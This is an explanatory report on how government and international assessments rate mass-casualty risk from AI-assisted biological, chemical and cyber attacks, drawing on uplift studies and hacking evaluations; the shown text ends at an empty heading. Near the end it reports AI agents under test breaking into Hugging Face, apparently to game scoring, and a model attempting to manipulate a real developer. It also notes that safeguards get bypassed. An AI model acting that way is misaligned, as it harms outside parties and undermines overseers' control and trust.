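# How government and international assessments rate near-term mass-casualty risk from AI misuse

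## Who has assessed this risk, and does anyone give odds?

Since 2023, the UK government, an international panel of scientists and several US bodies have published assessments of whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks that kill many. They all cover misuse risk, the risk that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm, which excludes accidents and AI that acts against its users' wishes. Officials seldom define a "mass-casualty event" by a number of deaths. Here the term means a single incident that kills at least 100 people.

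The assessments rate this risk in words. As far as the published record shows, none gives a probability that an AI-assisted attack will kill 100 or more people in any year up to 2030. Some do give probabilities for related questions, such as whether AI would fully automate hacking by 2025 or how much AI progress might speed up.

### The documents and their authors

The earliest core document is the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that officials wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, commented on the text, but it represents neither their views nor government policy.

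The UK government's *Frontier AI* covers only highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. The report excludes powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. It also deliberately concentrates on evidence for risks, though it acknowledges that some experts think some of those risks are overstated.

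The paper's annexes cover different periods. Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, draws on intelligence assessments as well as research, expert insight and open sources. It leaves out military uses. It stops at 2025 because the technology was moving fast and specialists did not agree on how to measure what models could do. Annexes A and C, from the Government Office for Science, include scenarios that run to 2030. These describe possible futures without indicating how likely they are.

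The governments at Bletchley Park also agreed to support an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025. Its 96 contributing experts included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The UK's AI institute helps to run the secretariat, but the independent writers had full discretion over the content. Both editions synthesise existing research. They do not recommend policies or represent the views of the governments that backed them.

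The international reports also cover general-purpose AI but define it differently. They count a model as general-purpose if people can adapt it to a wide variety of tasks within a single science, so they include AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 is an AI-enabled biological tool, a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological entities. The international reports include many of these tools, while the UK paper of 2023 sets them aside. This difference matters for any comparison of their judgments about biological risk.

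The 2025 edition covers evidence published before 5 December 2024, and its outlook is for "the coming years", with no fixed end date. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it includes no models released in 2026. It presents four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but give no odds.

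Two of the American documents came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to study how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the department published its own report in 2024. The order also required the Department of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government on science. The Academies' committee of outside experts published its report in March 2025, concentrating on what AI-enabled biological tools could do at the time and what developments to watch for. Unlike the international panel, the committee made recommendations.

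The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment is an annual report that gives Congress the agencies' joint view of threats of every kind, with AI as one topic among many. It and the DHS report represent the views of parts of a government, unlike the UK discussion paper, the international reports and the Academies' study.

### Capability, threat and risk

Much of the confusion about these assessments comes from loose use of the words "capability", "threat" and "risk". Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a capability as a task or function that a person or an AI system can perform, together with how competently they perform it. The UK government defines a threat in Annex B as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". The 2026 glossary defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm".

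A test can measure a capability, such as whether a model can explain why an experiment with a virus failed and how to fix it. A threat exists once somebody wants to use the model to make a weapon. To put a number on the risk, an analyst would also have to estimate how often such people try, how often they succeed and how many people would die when they did.

Annex B defines risk more loosely, as "a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts", without mentioning probability. Somewhat oddly, it still has a numerical scale for probability, while the report that includes probability in its definition has no such scale.

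Most of the evidence concerns capabilities, or else *uplift*: how much better people do a task with AI than with some baseline, usually the internet alone. An uplift study gives one group access to a model, withholds it from another group and compares their results. This is closer to risk than a test of the model by itself, but a gap remains, and some simple arithmetic shows where it lies. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts at an attack each year, *p₀* the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and *p₁* the chance that it succeeds with AI. If everyone who tries uses AI, and AI does not change how many people try, then the expected number of extra successful attacks each year is

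*n* × (*p₁* − *p₀*).

In an invented example with one attempt a year, AI doubles the chance of success. This adds one percentage point to the yearly risk if the chance without AI is 1%, but only a hundredth of a point if it is 0.01%. An uplift study might establish the doubling, at least on a harmless stand-in for the real task. But it cannot supply the number of attempts, *n*, and it provides little information about the true chance of success without AI, *p₀*. It also doesn't show whether AI would raise *n* by drawing in people who would otherwise never have tried.

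Who receives the uplift also matters. Bengio describes a novice as typically having a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant discipline, and an expert as typically having a PhD or more. But in the studies behind the 2025 report, some evaluators count any member of the public as a novice, some reserve "expert" for people with decades of experience in a specialism, and some define neither word. "Helps novices" can therefore refer to a small group of biology graduates or to most of the adult population, which makes a large difference to *n*.

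The biological assessments also refer repeatedly to *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing laboratory work rather than by reading. In Annex B, the UK government lists it among the barriers to making chemical, biological and radiological weapons, along with obtaining components and manufacturing equipment. How far AI can replace tacit knowledge is one of the main questions in the debate about biological risk.

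### The probability yardstick

British officials use a standard probability yardstick that ties each of a small set of phrases to a range of probabilities, so that readers do not have to guess what an analyst meant by "unlikely". It is printed in Annex B as follows.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
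| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The scale has gaps between its ranges, so no phrase covers 7% or 38%, and analysts who use it have to choose the range just above or just below.

The judgment that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" means a 25–35% chance on the yardstick. That is higher than "unlikely" suggests in ordinary speech, and a good deal higher than most people would accept for something they wanted to avoid. The outcome alone could not settle whether the estimate was sound, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. The judgment also covers only a capability, and doesn't estimate how many attacks would follow or whether anyone would die in them.

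The other instructive case concerns sophisticated physical attacks. Attackers who had help from generative AI would still need materials and equipment, and the UK government's analysts judged that this reliance on supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to impede them, which corresponds to a probability of 95–100%. The remaining 0–5% is the chance that supply chains would stop being an impediment at all. The judgement is reassuring about that one obstacle, but it doesn't give the odds of an attack, because a determined group could still get past an obstacle that persists.

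The same officials wrote with equal confidence that generative AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated actors seeking to carry out attacks previously beyond their abilities. The two statements are compatible, since some barriers can fall while the physical ones remain, but quoting only one of them misrepresents the document.

The passage of Annex B closest to the mass-casualty question, under the heading of weapon instruction, uses "can" and "could", which are not terms on the probability yardstick. The UK government wrote that generative AI "can" help assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. It said other barriers would persist, but that they had been falling and AI "could" accelerate the fall. Elsewhere, Annex B gives a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that generative AI would speed up the development of some related technologies,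 including biotechnology, by 2025, when the forecast ends. It judges that any resulting increase in risk would "likely" (55–75%) come after 2025.

### Why the international reports have no such scale

The international reports give no equivalent of the yardstick for these risks. In a table on cyber threats, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, and they call its contribution to some other threats limited or secondary. They attach no numerical ranges to these terms, and their judgments concern what has already happened.

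The percentages that the 2026 edition gives for the future concern AI progress. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. These estimates are only indirectly relevant to misuse, because faster progress would bring dangerous capabilities sooner without making anyone more inclined to use them.

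The authors have reasons not to give odds. In the 2025 edition, Bengio notes that AI risk management lacks the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the main evidence gap for biological and chemical weapons was how to translate demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates. Testing whether AI helps people build a real weapon could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers often test harmless procedures instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Publishing the results can also be hazardous, and governments classify much of the relevant data.

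These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but weaker reasons to give no range at all. British analysts also work with incomplete evidence, and the yardstick is meant to let them tell readers roughly how probable they think something is. Without a range, two members of an expert panel can agree on a sentence while one has 1% in mind and the other 20%.

### The National Risk Register

The UK government publishes likelihoods for other dangers in its *National Risk Register 2026*, released on 14 July 2026. The register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and it covers the likelihood and potential impact of a broad range of them. If an official British estimate for AI misuse were public, it would naturally appear there.

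The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) refers to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden emergency, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The register puts chronic risks under their own heading, outside the matrix that sets out other risks by likelihood and impact. It therefore appears that the 2025 register gave neither a likelihood nor a death toll for AI misuse.

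The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026), at a time when AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more widespread. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced that the additions include cyberattacks. Among these are attacks on water infrastructure, digital infrastructure and police systems, and some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported. It is unconfirmed whether the new edition also scores AI misuse separately. A score for an attack on the water supply would not show how much of the danger came from AI and how much from hackers who could have carried out the attack without it.

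## How much do they think AI helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Official assessors have grown more worried about biological and chemical weapons since 2023, mainly because AI models have improved quickly on written tests of the relevant knowledge. There is much less evidence that the models help people with the laboratory work. Most assessors accept that AI makes information easier to get, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. They have not settled how much the danger grows when only the information becomes easier to get.

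### The verdicts of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 the UK government judged that the impact of current AI systems on biological and chemical security risks was "still limited". Officials thought near-future models could do more. They noted that existing models could already tailor scientific explanations to the user, had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, and could send instructions to laboratory robots. They added that experts disagreed about the size of the risk.

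None of this showed whether a user with a search engine would have done just as well. The officials acknowledged that studies did "not yet control for this". Nobody had measured uplift, so there was little more evidence for the word "limited" than for an alarming verdict.

DHS published its full report in June 2024. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), DHS wrote that the spread of more capable AI tools might eventually change the threats facing the United States, for instance by affecting how attackers get hold of such weapons or the "likelihood of a successful CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] attack". In another passage, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), DHS warned of "malign actors’ enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct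 CBRN attacks".

The department's reasons were that publicly available AI tools could make it easier to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons, and that American rules on biological and chemical security, and their enforcement, already had known weaknesses. Access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, but Nextgov reported that the department also worried about "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers and might let someone work without their own laboratory, perhaps anonymously.

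The report mostly uses "may" and "could". Mary Ellen Callahan, who headed the DHS office responsible for it, was firmer in an interview for GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, saying that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors". Her statement is compatible with the British verdict of eight months earlier, though it sounds much stronger. AI could lower barriers for everyone and still have only a small effect on the number of successful attacks.

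### What changed with OpenAI's o1

The first studies to compare AI with the internet were fairly reassuring. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 60–75% of a set of questions relevant to biological weapons. But researchers who tested a range of models found that plans made with AI help were not significantly better than plans made using the internet alone.

By January 2025 Bengio had newer results to report, from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, released in September 2024.

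| Test | Earlier OpenAI model | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators rated its weapon plans above those of PhD-level experts | – | 72% |
| Evaluators preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones | 55% | 80% |
| It correctly identified errors in laboratory plans | 57% | 73% |
| It correctly answered questions about releasing a biological weapon | 15% | 80% |

The evaluators also found details in o1's plans that they could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and it raised its own assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium".

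The 72% figure reflects a preference between written plans. A plan that reads better than an expert's may still fail in the laboratory, and at that point nobody had published a test of whether this kind of help lets people succeed there. The jump from 15% to 80% is striking because only four months separated the two models, and because state weapons programmes have failed at mass production and effective dispersal. But the scores only measure how many questions the models answered correctly. OpenAI did not release the details of its tests on production and delivery, so Bengio could not say how well they captured the practical difficulties.

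OpenAI also did not test whether o1 helped novices. This is a serious gap because there are far more novices than experts, and an expert might have managed without the model. Even with a good plan, a novice would need expertise, materials and skilled physical work to carry it out. The model's laboratory instructions often left out crucial safety warnings, so someone who followed them might be hurt.

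Bengio concluded that AI was lowering some barriers, but that its real-world effect on weapons was still unclear. He also concluded that fast-rising test scores made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". He considered AI less likely to widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons because the materials are so hard to obtain.

### Toxins, modified pathogens and new viruses

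The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) covers AI-enabled biological tools such as AlphaFold, but not chatbots. It examines what these tools add to three possible misuses and reaches a different conclusion for each.

The committee found that available tools could already design new toxins or redesign known ones. Some of these might get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. The committee expected the harm to stay local because toxins do not spread from person to person. This excludes a pandemic, but an attack confined to one building could still kill 100 people and count as a mass-casualty event.

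Making an existing pathogen more virulent is harder. The committee thought AI tools might be able to model some very specific features linked to virulence, but that poor data and the complexity of living systems limited what the tools could do. A virus's ability to cause disease usually depends on many of its features at once, on the host, and on how the virus continues to evolve.

The committee said that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and that it knew of no dataset that could be used to train one. It added that such a tool would bring the largest AI-enabled increase in the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

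A lack of data is central to the committee's argument. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on about 200,000 that scientists had worked out by experiment over decades. No comparable dataset links the genetic sequences of viruses to their behaviour. One public database holds more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but scientists have measured properties such as how well the virus escapes antibodies for only a small fraction of them. The National Academies explained that even for a family of harmless viruses used in gene therapy, where better data exist, researchers have AI generate many candidates and then test them in repeated rounds. The committee also argued that better design software does nothing to remove the bottleneck of physical production.

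Within a year, researchers had used a biological foundation model, a broad model trained on biological data, to generate a "significantly modified virus from scratch", according to Bengio and colleagues. They called it the first generative AI design at the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people.

The committee's general statement that no tool could "currently" design a virus appears to have been right when it was written, but this result makes it out of date. The result also weakens the claim about training data, at least for viruses of this type. The phrase "significantly modified" suggests that the new virus had a recognisable natural relative, which would put it between the committee's categories of modified pathogens and entirely new viruses.

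The committee's reasoning about human disease still holds. A virus that reproduces inside bacteria is no evidence that a model can predict how a virus will spread between people or how sick it will make them. The committee found the data most lacking for those two properties. Someone also had to physically make the virus. Bengio and colleagues reported that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents, but nobody knows whether a design works until someone tests it, and AI-generated designs often fail.

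The National Academies expected their findings to become outdated, so they recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which developments should prompt a new assessment. One such development was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one able to copy itself. The bacterial virus comes close enough to justify a new assessment, although a single success does not show that a model can do this predictably.

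Access to biological AI tools is loosely controlled. Researchers in one study cited by Bengio and colleagues judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which implies that about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both high-risk and free for anyone to download. Another survey found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools.

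### Why developers "could not rule out" helping novices

During 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues named three cases:

- OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", its label for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It called this precautionary, since it lacked definitive evidence.
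- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find it.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added safeguards.

A company that says it "cannot rule out" meaningful help from its model has not shown that the model gives any. With earlier models, a developer could conclude from poor test results that the model was too weak to matter. Once a model passes most of the tests, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to rely on safeguards or the difficulty of the physical work to keep the risk low.

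The change is still informative because, within a year, three competing companies could not sustain the same argument, and each restricted its own product as a result. The safeguards mostly filter dangerous questions and answers. They have improved, but researchers have still found ways around them, and users can remove many safeguards from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download.

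One study also found some direct evidence of uplift. Models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone on harmless stand-ins for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, and their results were generally not statistically significant. But Bengio and colleagues cautioned that those studies were small, may have used unrepresentative participants, and dated quickly as models improved. They concluded that AI could probably help substantially more than the internet, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this. They remained very uncertain about the effect on overall risk. The evidence on chemical weapons is even weaker, because evaluators had paid less attention to them than to biological weapons.

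### The virology test

In the most quoted result from the 2026 edition, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting depends partly on tacit knowledge, and many people had expected the need for such knowledge to protect against misuse for longer. Bengio and colleagues took the result as a sign that AI can supply some of that knowledge.

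The 94% figure is a ranking against experts, not a probability, and a model can beat nearly every expert on a hard test while still getting many of the questions wrong. The test also measured the model alone. A novice using it would have to notice that an experiment had failed, describe the failure accurately, and then carry out the advice by hand.

Troubleshooting is also only one part of a long project, and how much help with it matters depends on where people usually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has five independent stages and a novice has a 50% chance of passing each. The chance of finishing is about 3%. If AI guaranteed success at one stage, that chance would double to about 6%. But if the novice had started with only a 5% chance at that stage, the same help would raise the chance of finishing from 0.3% to 6%, a twentyfold increase. Researchers can't tell from the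 virology score which case is closer to reality, so they have to test novices in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The trial tested whether help from mid-2025 AI models improved their performance. The help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The paper came out in February 2026, too late for that year's international report.

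This is better evidence of what novices can do than any of the scores above. Because participants were randomly assigned, differences in talent or motivation between the groups should be due to chance, and participants had to do the work instead of writing about it. The result suggests that in 2025 there was still a wide gap between knowing how to do the work and being able to do it, as the more sceptical experts had argued.

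A trial of 153 people can miss a moderate effect, so this result does not show that AI gave no help. If the participants were split evenly and half of the unaided novices could complete a task, AI would have to raise that share by about 22 percentage points for a standard statistical test to detect the improvement four times in five. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected and might still matter for a weapon.

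The finding also applies only to novices, while OpenAI's warning about o1 concerned experts. The trial used models available in mid-2025, and much stronger ones had replaced them by December 2026, so the trial is a useful baseline but a poor guide to what a novice could do with the newest systems.

### The intelligence agencies' near-silence

In its March 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) warned that advances in biotechnology, including bioinformatics and synthetic biology, "could lead to novel biological threats". That warning is in the section on weapons of mass destruction, which does not mention AI. In the section on AI, the agencies wrote that it "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design", but that passage is about the defence industry and does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

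The 2026 assessment put far more emphasis on AI than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, according to Defense One (2026), although in 2024 the agencies had already raised the possibility that AI could be used to develop new chemical weapons.

The agencies may be silent because they consider the risk small, but there are other possible explanations. The public assessment concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, primarily over the next year, and the agencies keep further detail for classified briefings. Its discussion of biological and chemical weapons is also largely about states, several of which probably already have such programmes and have less need of help from a chatbot. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that the most likely terrorist attacker inside the United States was a lone offender, and gave as one example the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day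 2025. Help from AI could matter most to a lone offender, but the agencies did not make that connection.

AI companies have started to publish evidence about real users. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page threat report with several case studies in which scientific researchers used its models to develop biological weapons. If that description is accurate, the cases offer some evidence about how often people try, which laboratory trials cannot measure. They also involve trained scientists, so they fit the concern about experts better than the concern about novices. But case studies have no comparison group, so they cannot establish how far those researchers would have got without AI.

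## Do they expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to cause deaths?

The assessments predict that AI will make cyberattacks faster, more frequent and easier to launch, and several warn about risks to critical infrastructure such as power, water and health care. They don't estimate how many people such attacks might kill. Their forecasts are mostly about how much of an attack AI can carry out without human help, and events in 2026 have already made some of them outdated.

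### From a hacked network to a death

A cyberattack can kill people only through something that depends on computers. Attackers might shut down a service. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, can leave a hospital without test results, and a long power cut can stop the pumps that supply a town with water. Attackers might also take over an industrial control system, the computers that run machinery in places like power stations and chemical plants, and make the equipment run dangerously.

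Losing a service tends to harm people indirectly, for instance when treatment comes too late. An outage would probably have to be long or widespread to kill 100 people in one incident. Taking over a dangerous plant could kill many people at once, but it is harder because the attacker has to get from the office network to the control system, understand that particular plant and defeat its safety equipment.

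Officials have written little about either route. In its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government noted that attackers already frequently targeted energy, transport, health care and finance. It listed physical harm among the effects of cyberattacks on the public, alongside lost money, emotional distress and lost access to services, but did not estimate how often people are hurt or how badly.

The 2025 international report gave Stuxnet as an example of an attack on control systems. This malicious software disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities by manipulating their hardware. The report said there was no known public evidence that anyone had used AI to automate or escalate attacks of this kind. Stuxnet shows that code can damage machinery, but it is little help in estimating how many people a similar attack might kill.

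There are more recent examples of cyberattacks affecting hospitals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has highlighted a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which it said had a significant impact on citizens. The attackers wanted money. Criminals like these can endanger patients without intending to hurt anyone, so a count of people who want to cause mass casualties would not include them.

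AI can also be the target of an attack. British officials judged in 2023 that physical risks would "likely" rise (a 55–75% chance on their probability yardstick) as organisations built generative AI into infrastructure. Some of that risk comes from attackers manipulating AI that helps run a service, and some from malfunctions, which are not misuse.

### How the verdicts changed up to February 2026

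In Annex B, the UK government ranked digital risks as the most likely to materialise by 2025 and the highest in impact. The ranking is limited evidence that officials expected deaths, because the digital category included fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as well as hacking, and most of the harms officials compared are not lethal.

They considered AI "unlikely" (25–35%) to fully automate hacking by 2025, and described experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection as much less mature than AI-written phishing. In the main paper, the UK government said existing models gave attackers limited help, because the models often invented information or gave useless answers. In January 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

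A year later, the international panel still described the risk as growing but limited. AI systems could do simple and moderately difficult hacking tasks, but on one set of challenges, models working without guidance solved none that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had broken into a real network on its own.

Bengio and colleagues reached a considerably stronger verdict in February 2026, finding strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were using AI. Underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools that let less skilled people launch attacks. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, along with others they had not planted. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the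 work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

Both figures may overstate what AI can do. A system that finds flaws by reading a program's source code may do much worse when the code is hidden, as it often is from real attackers. The 80–90% figure measures effort, and the work left to people may have included the hardest decisions. Even so, a team that does only a tenth of the work itself could in principle run up to ten times as many operations.

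Bengio and colleagues had seen no report of a real-world cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage without human help. They said this was because AI systems could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

They also compared trends in four types of malicious activity between 2024 and 2025 and judged how far AI had contributed to each.

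| Activity | Trend | Contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Sustained high level | Likely |
| Theft of data and passwords | Increase | Apparently limited, and secondary to other causes |
| Developing attacks and turning flaws into weapons | Increase | Some, but probably secondary to other causes |

AI's role was clearest in deceiving people and least clear in more technical work. Deception still matters for infrastructure, because most attackers first get into an organisation by tricking an employee. But Bengio and colleagues warned that any rise in recorded attacks would be hard to attribute to AI, because defenders might also have become better at spotting them.

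### The Mythos tests

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the company also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful, so official tests of the same model are valuable.

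The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran those tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. AISI also tested the model in a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

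The institute's second simulation is closer to how a cyberattack might kill people. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed this test in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial part, so the test showed little about its ability to attack machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, which the institute received later, completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts and took over the company network in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

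With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the rise from three to six could be chance. However, a modest success rate is less reassuring in hacking than in most fields, because software can repeat failed attempts automatically. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 97%. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, and a failed one might alert the defenders.

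AISI's simulations had no defenders and lacked the monitoring that real organisations often have. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but they could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. That uncertainty is less reassuring for hospitals than for banks, since many hospitals have small security budgets and old equipment.

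AI's ability to carry out longer attacks has also been improving quickly. AISI measures this by the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the institute had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more and could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

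Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. If two companies had reached this level within a short time, restricting one model could only delay attackers' access to these capabilities.

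The February conclusion that AI could not carry out a full attack on its own was therefore out of date within about two months, at least for undefended networks. This does not contradict the observation that nobody had reported such an attack in the real world.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was a failure during testing, not misuse by an attacker. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

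AISI had a smaller failure of its own in the same month. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI staff found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI was testing without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer.

The incidents are evidence about capability, even though nobody directed the agents at those victims. The Hugging Face case suggests that AI agents can break into a real company's systems without a human attacker guiding them, which no one had reported when the February assessment came out. It is weak evidence about hospitals or power stations, whose systems and defences are different, and it had none of the physical consequences that would make an attack lethal.

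### The British forecast to 2027

The most specific official forecast still running is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC. The agency judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027, meaning a 25–35% chance. It expected skilled people to remain involved, with AI speeding up parts of the work.

That estimate now looks too low. The analysts made it almost a year before a model first completed AISI's company-network attack, and the reasons for expecting people to remain necessary have weakened considerably. The analysts could still defend it by pointing to the word "advanced", since taking over a small network with no defenders is not an advanced attack by the standards of a professional intelligence service.

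The NCSC also saw a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences stayed as they were or lagged behind. The forecast does not cover the attacks or deaths that might follow.

The NCSC was more confident about a narrower danger, that attackers will exploit newly announced software flaws before users install the supplier's fix. It reported that the time between announcement and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and judged that AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further. It considered it "highly likely" (80–90%) that this would add to the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, especially where industrial equipment is poorly secured. Organisations that run such equipment often cannot install fixes within days, because they must first test every change to avoid interrupting the service.

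### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws, and then fix them. None of the assessments makes a firm prediction about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more in the long run, which is known as the offence-defence balance. In 2023 the UK government called the balance uncertain but thought defence might lag at first, because repairing flaws might require much more capable AI than existed at the time.

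The 2025 international report said AI would favour attackers if it automated tasks needed for an attack but not the matching tasks in defence, or if attackers had access to the best AI while some defenders did not. It gave hospitals and electricity substations as examples of places that might adopt AI defences late because of tight budgets or strict rules about new technology. A year later, Bengio and colleagues added that there was no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools. This holds back defenders in critical sectors, who need reliable tools, while attackers can use whatever works.

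The average cyber risk across the whole economy can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of deaths. AI might help most organisations defend themselves and still leave the weakest hospitals and water companies in more danger. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" (0–5%) that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and judged that a divide would "almost certainly" open between systems that kept pace and a large proportion that did not.

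Restricting the most capable models gives defenders some time. In 2025, models that anyone could download trailed the best restricted ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. If a lag of 6 to 10 months applied to Mythos Preview, freely available models would catch up with it between October 2026 and February 2027. But AISI cautioned that its findings did not predict whether freely available models would repeat the most recent jumps. British ministers have tried to use the time to prepare businesses. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that they wrote an open letter asking boards to make cybersecurity a priority.

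### Deaths in the official record

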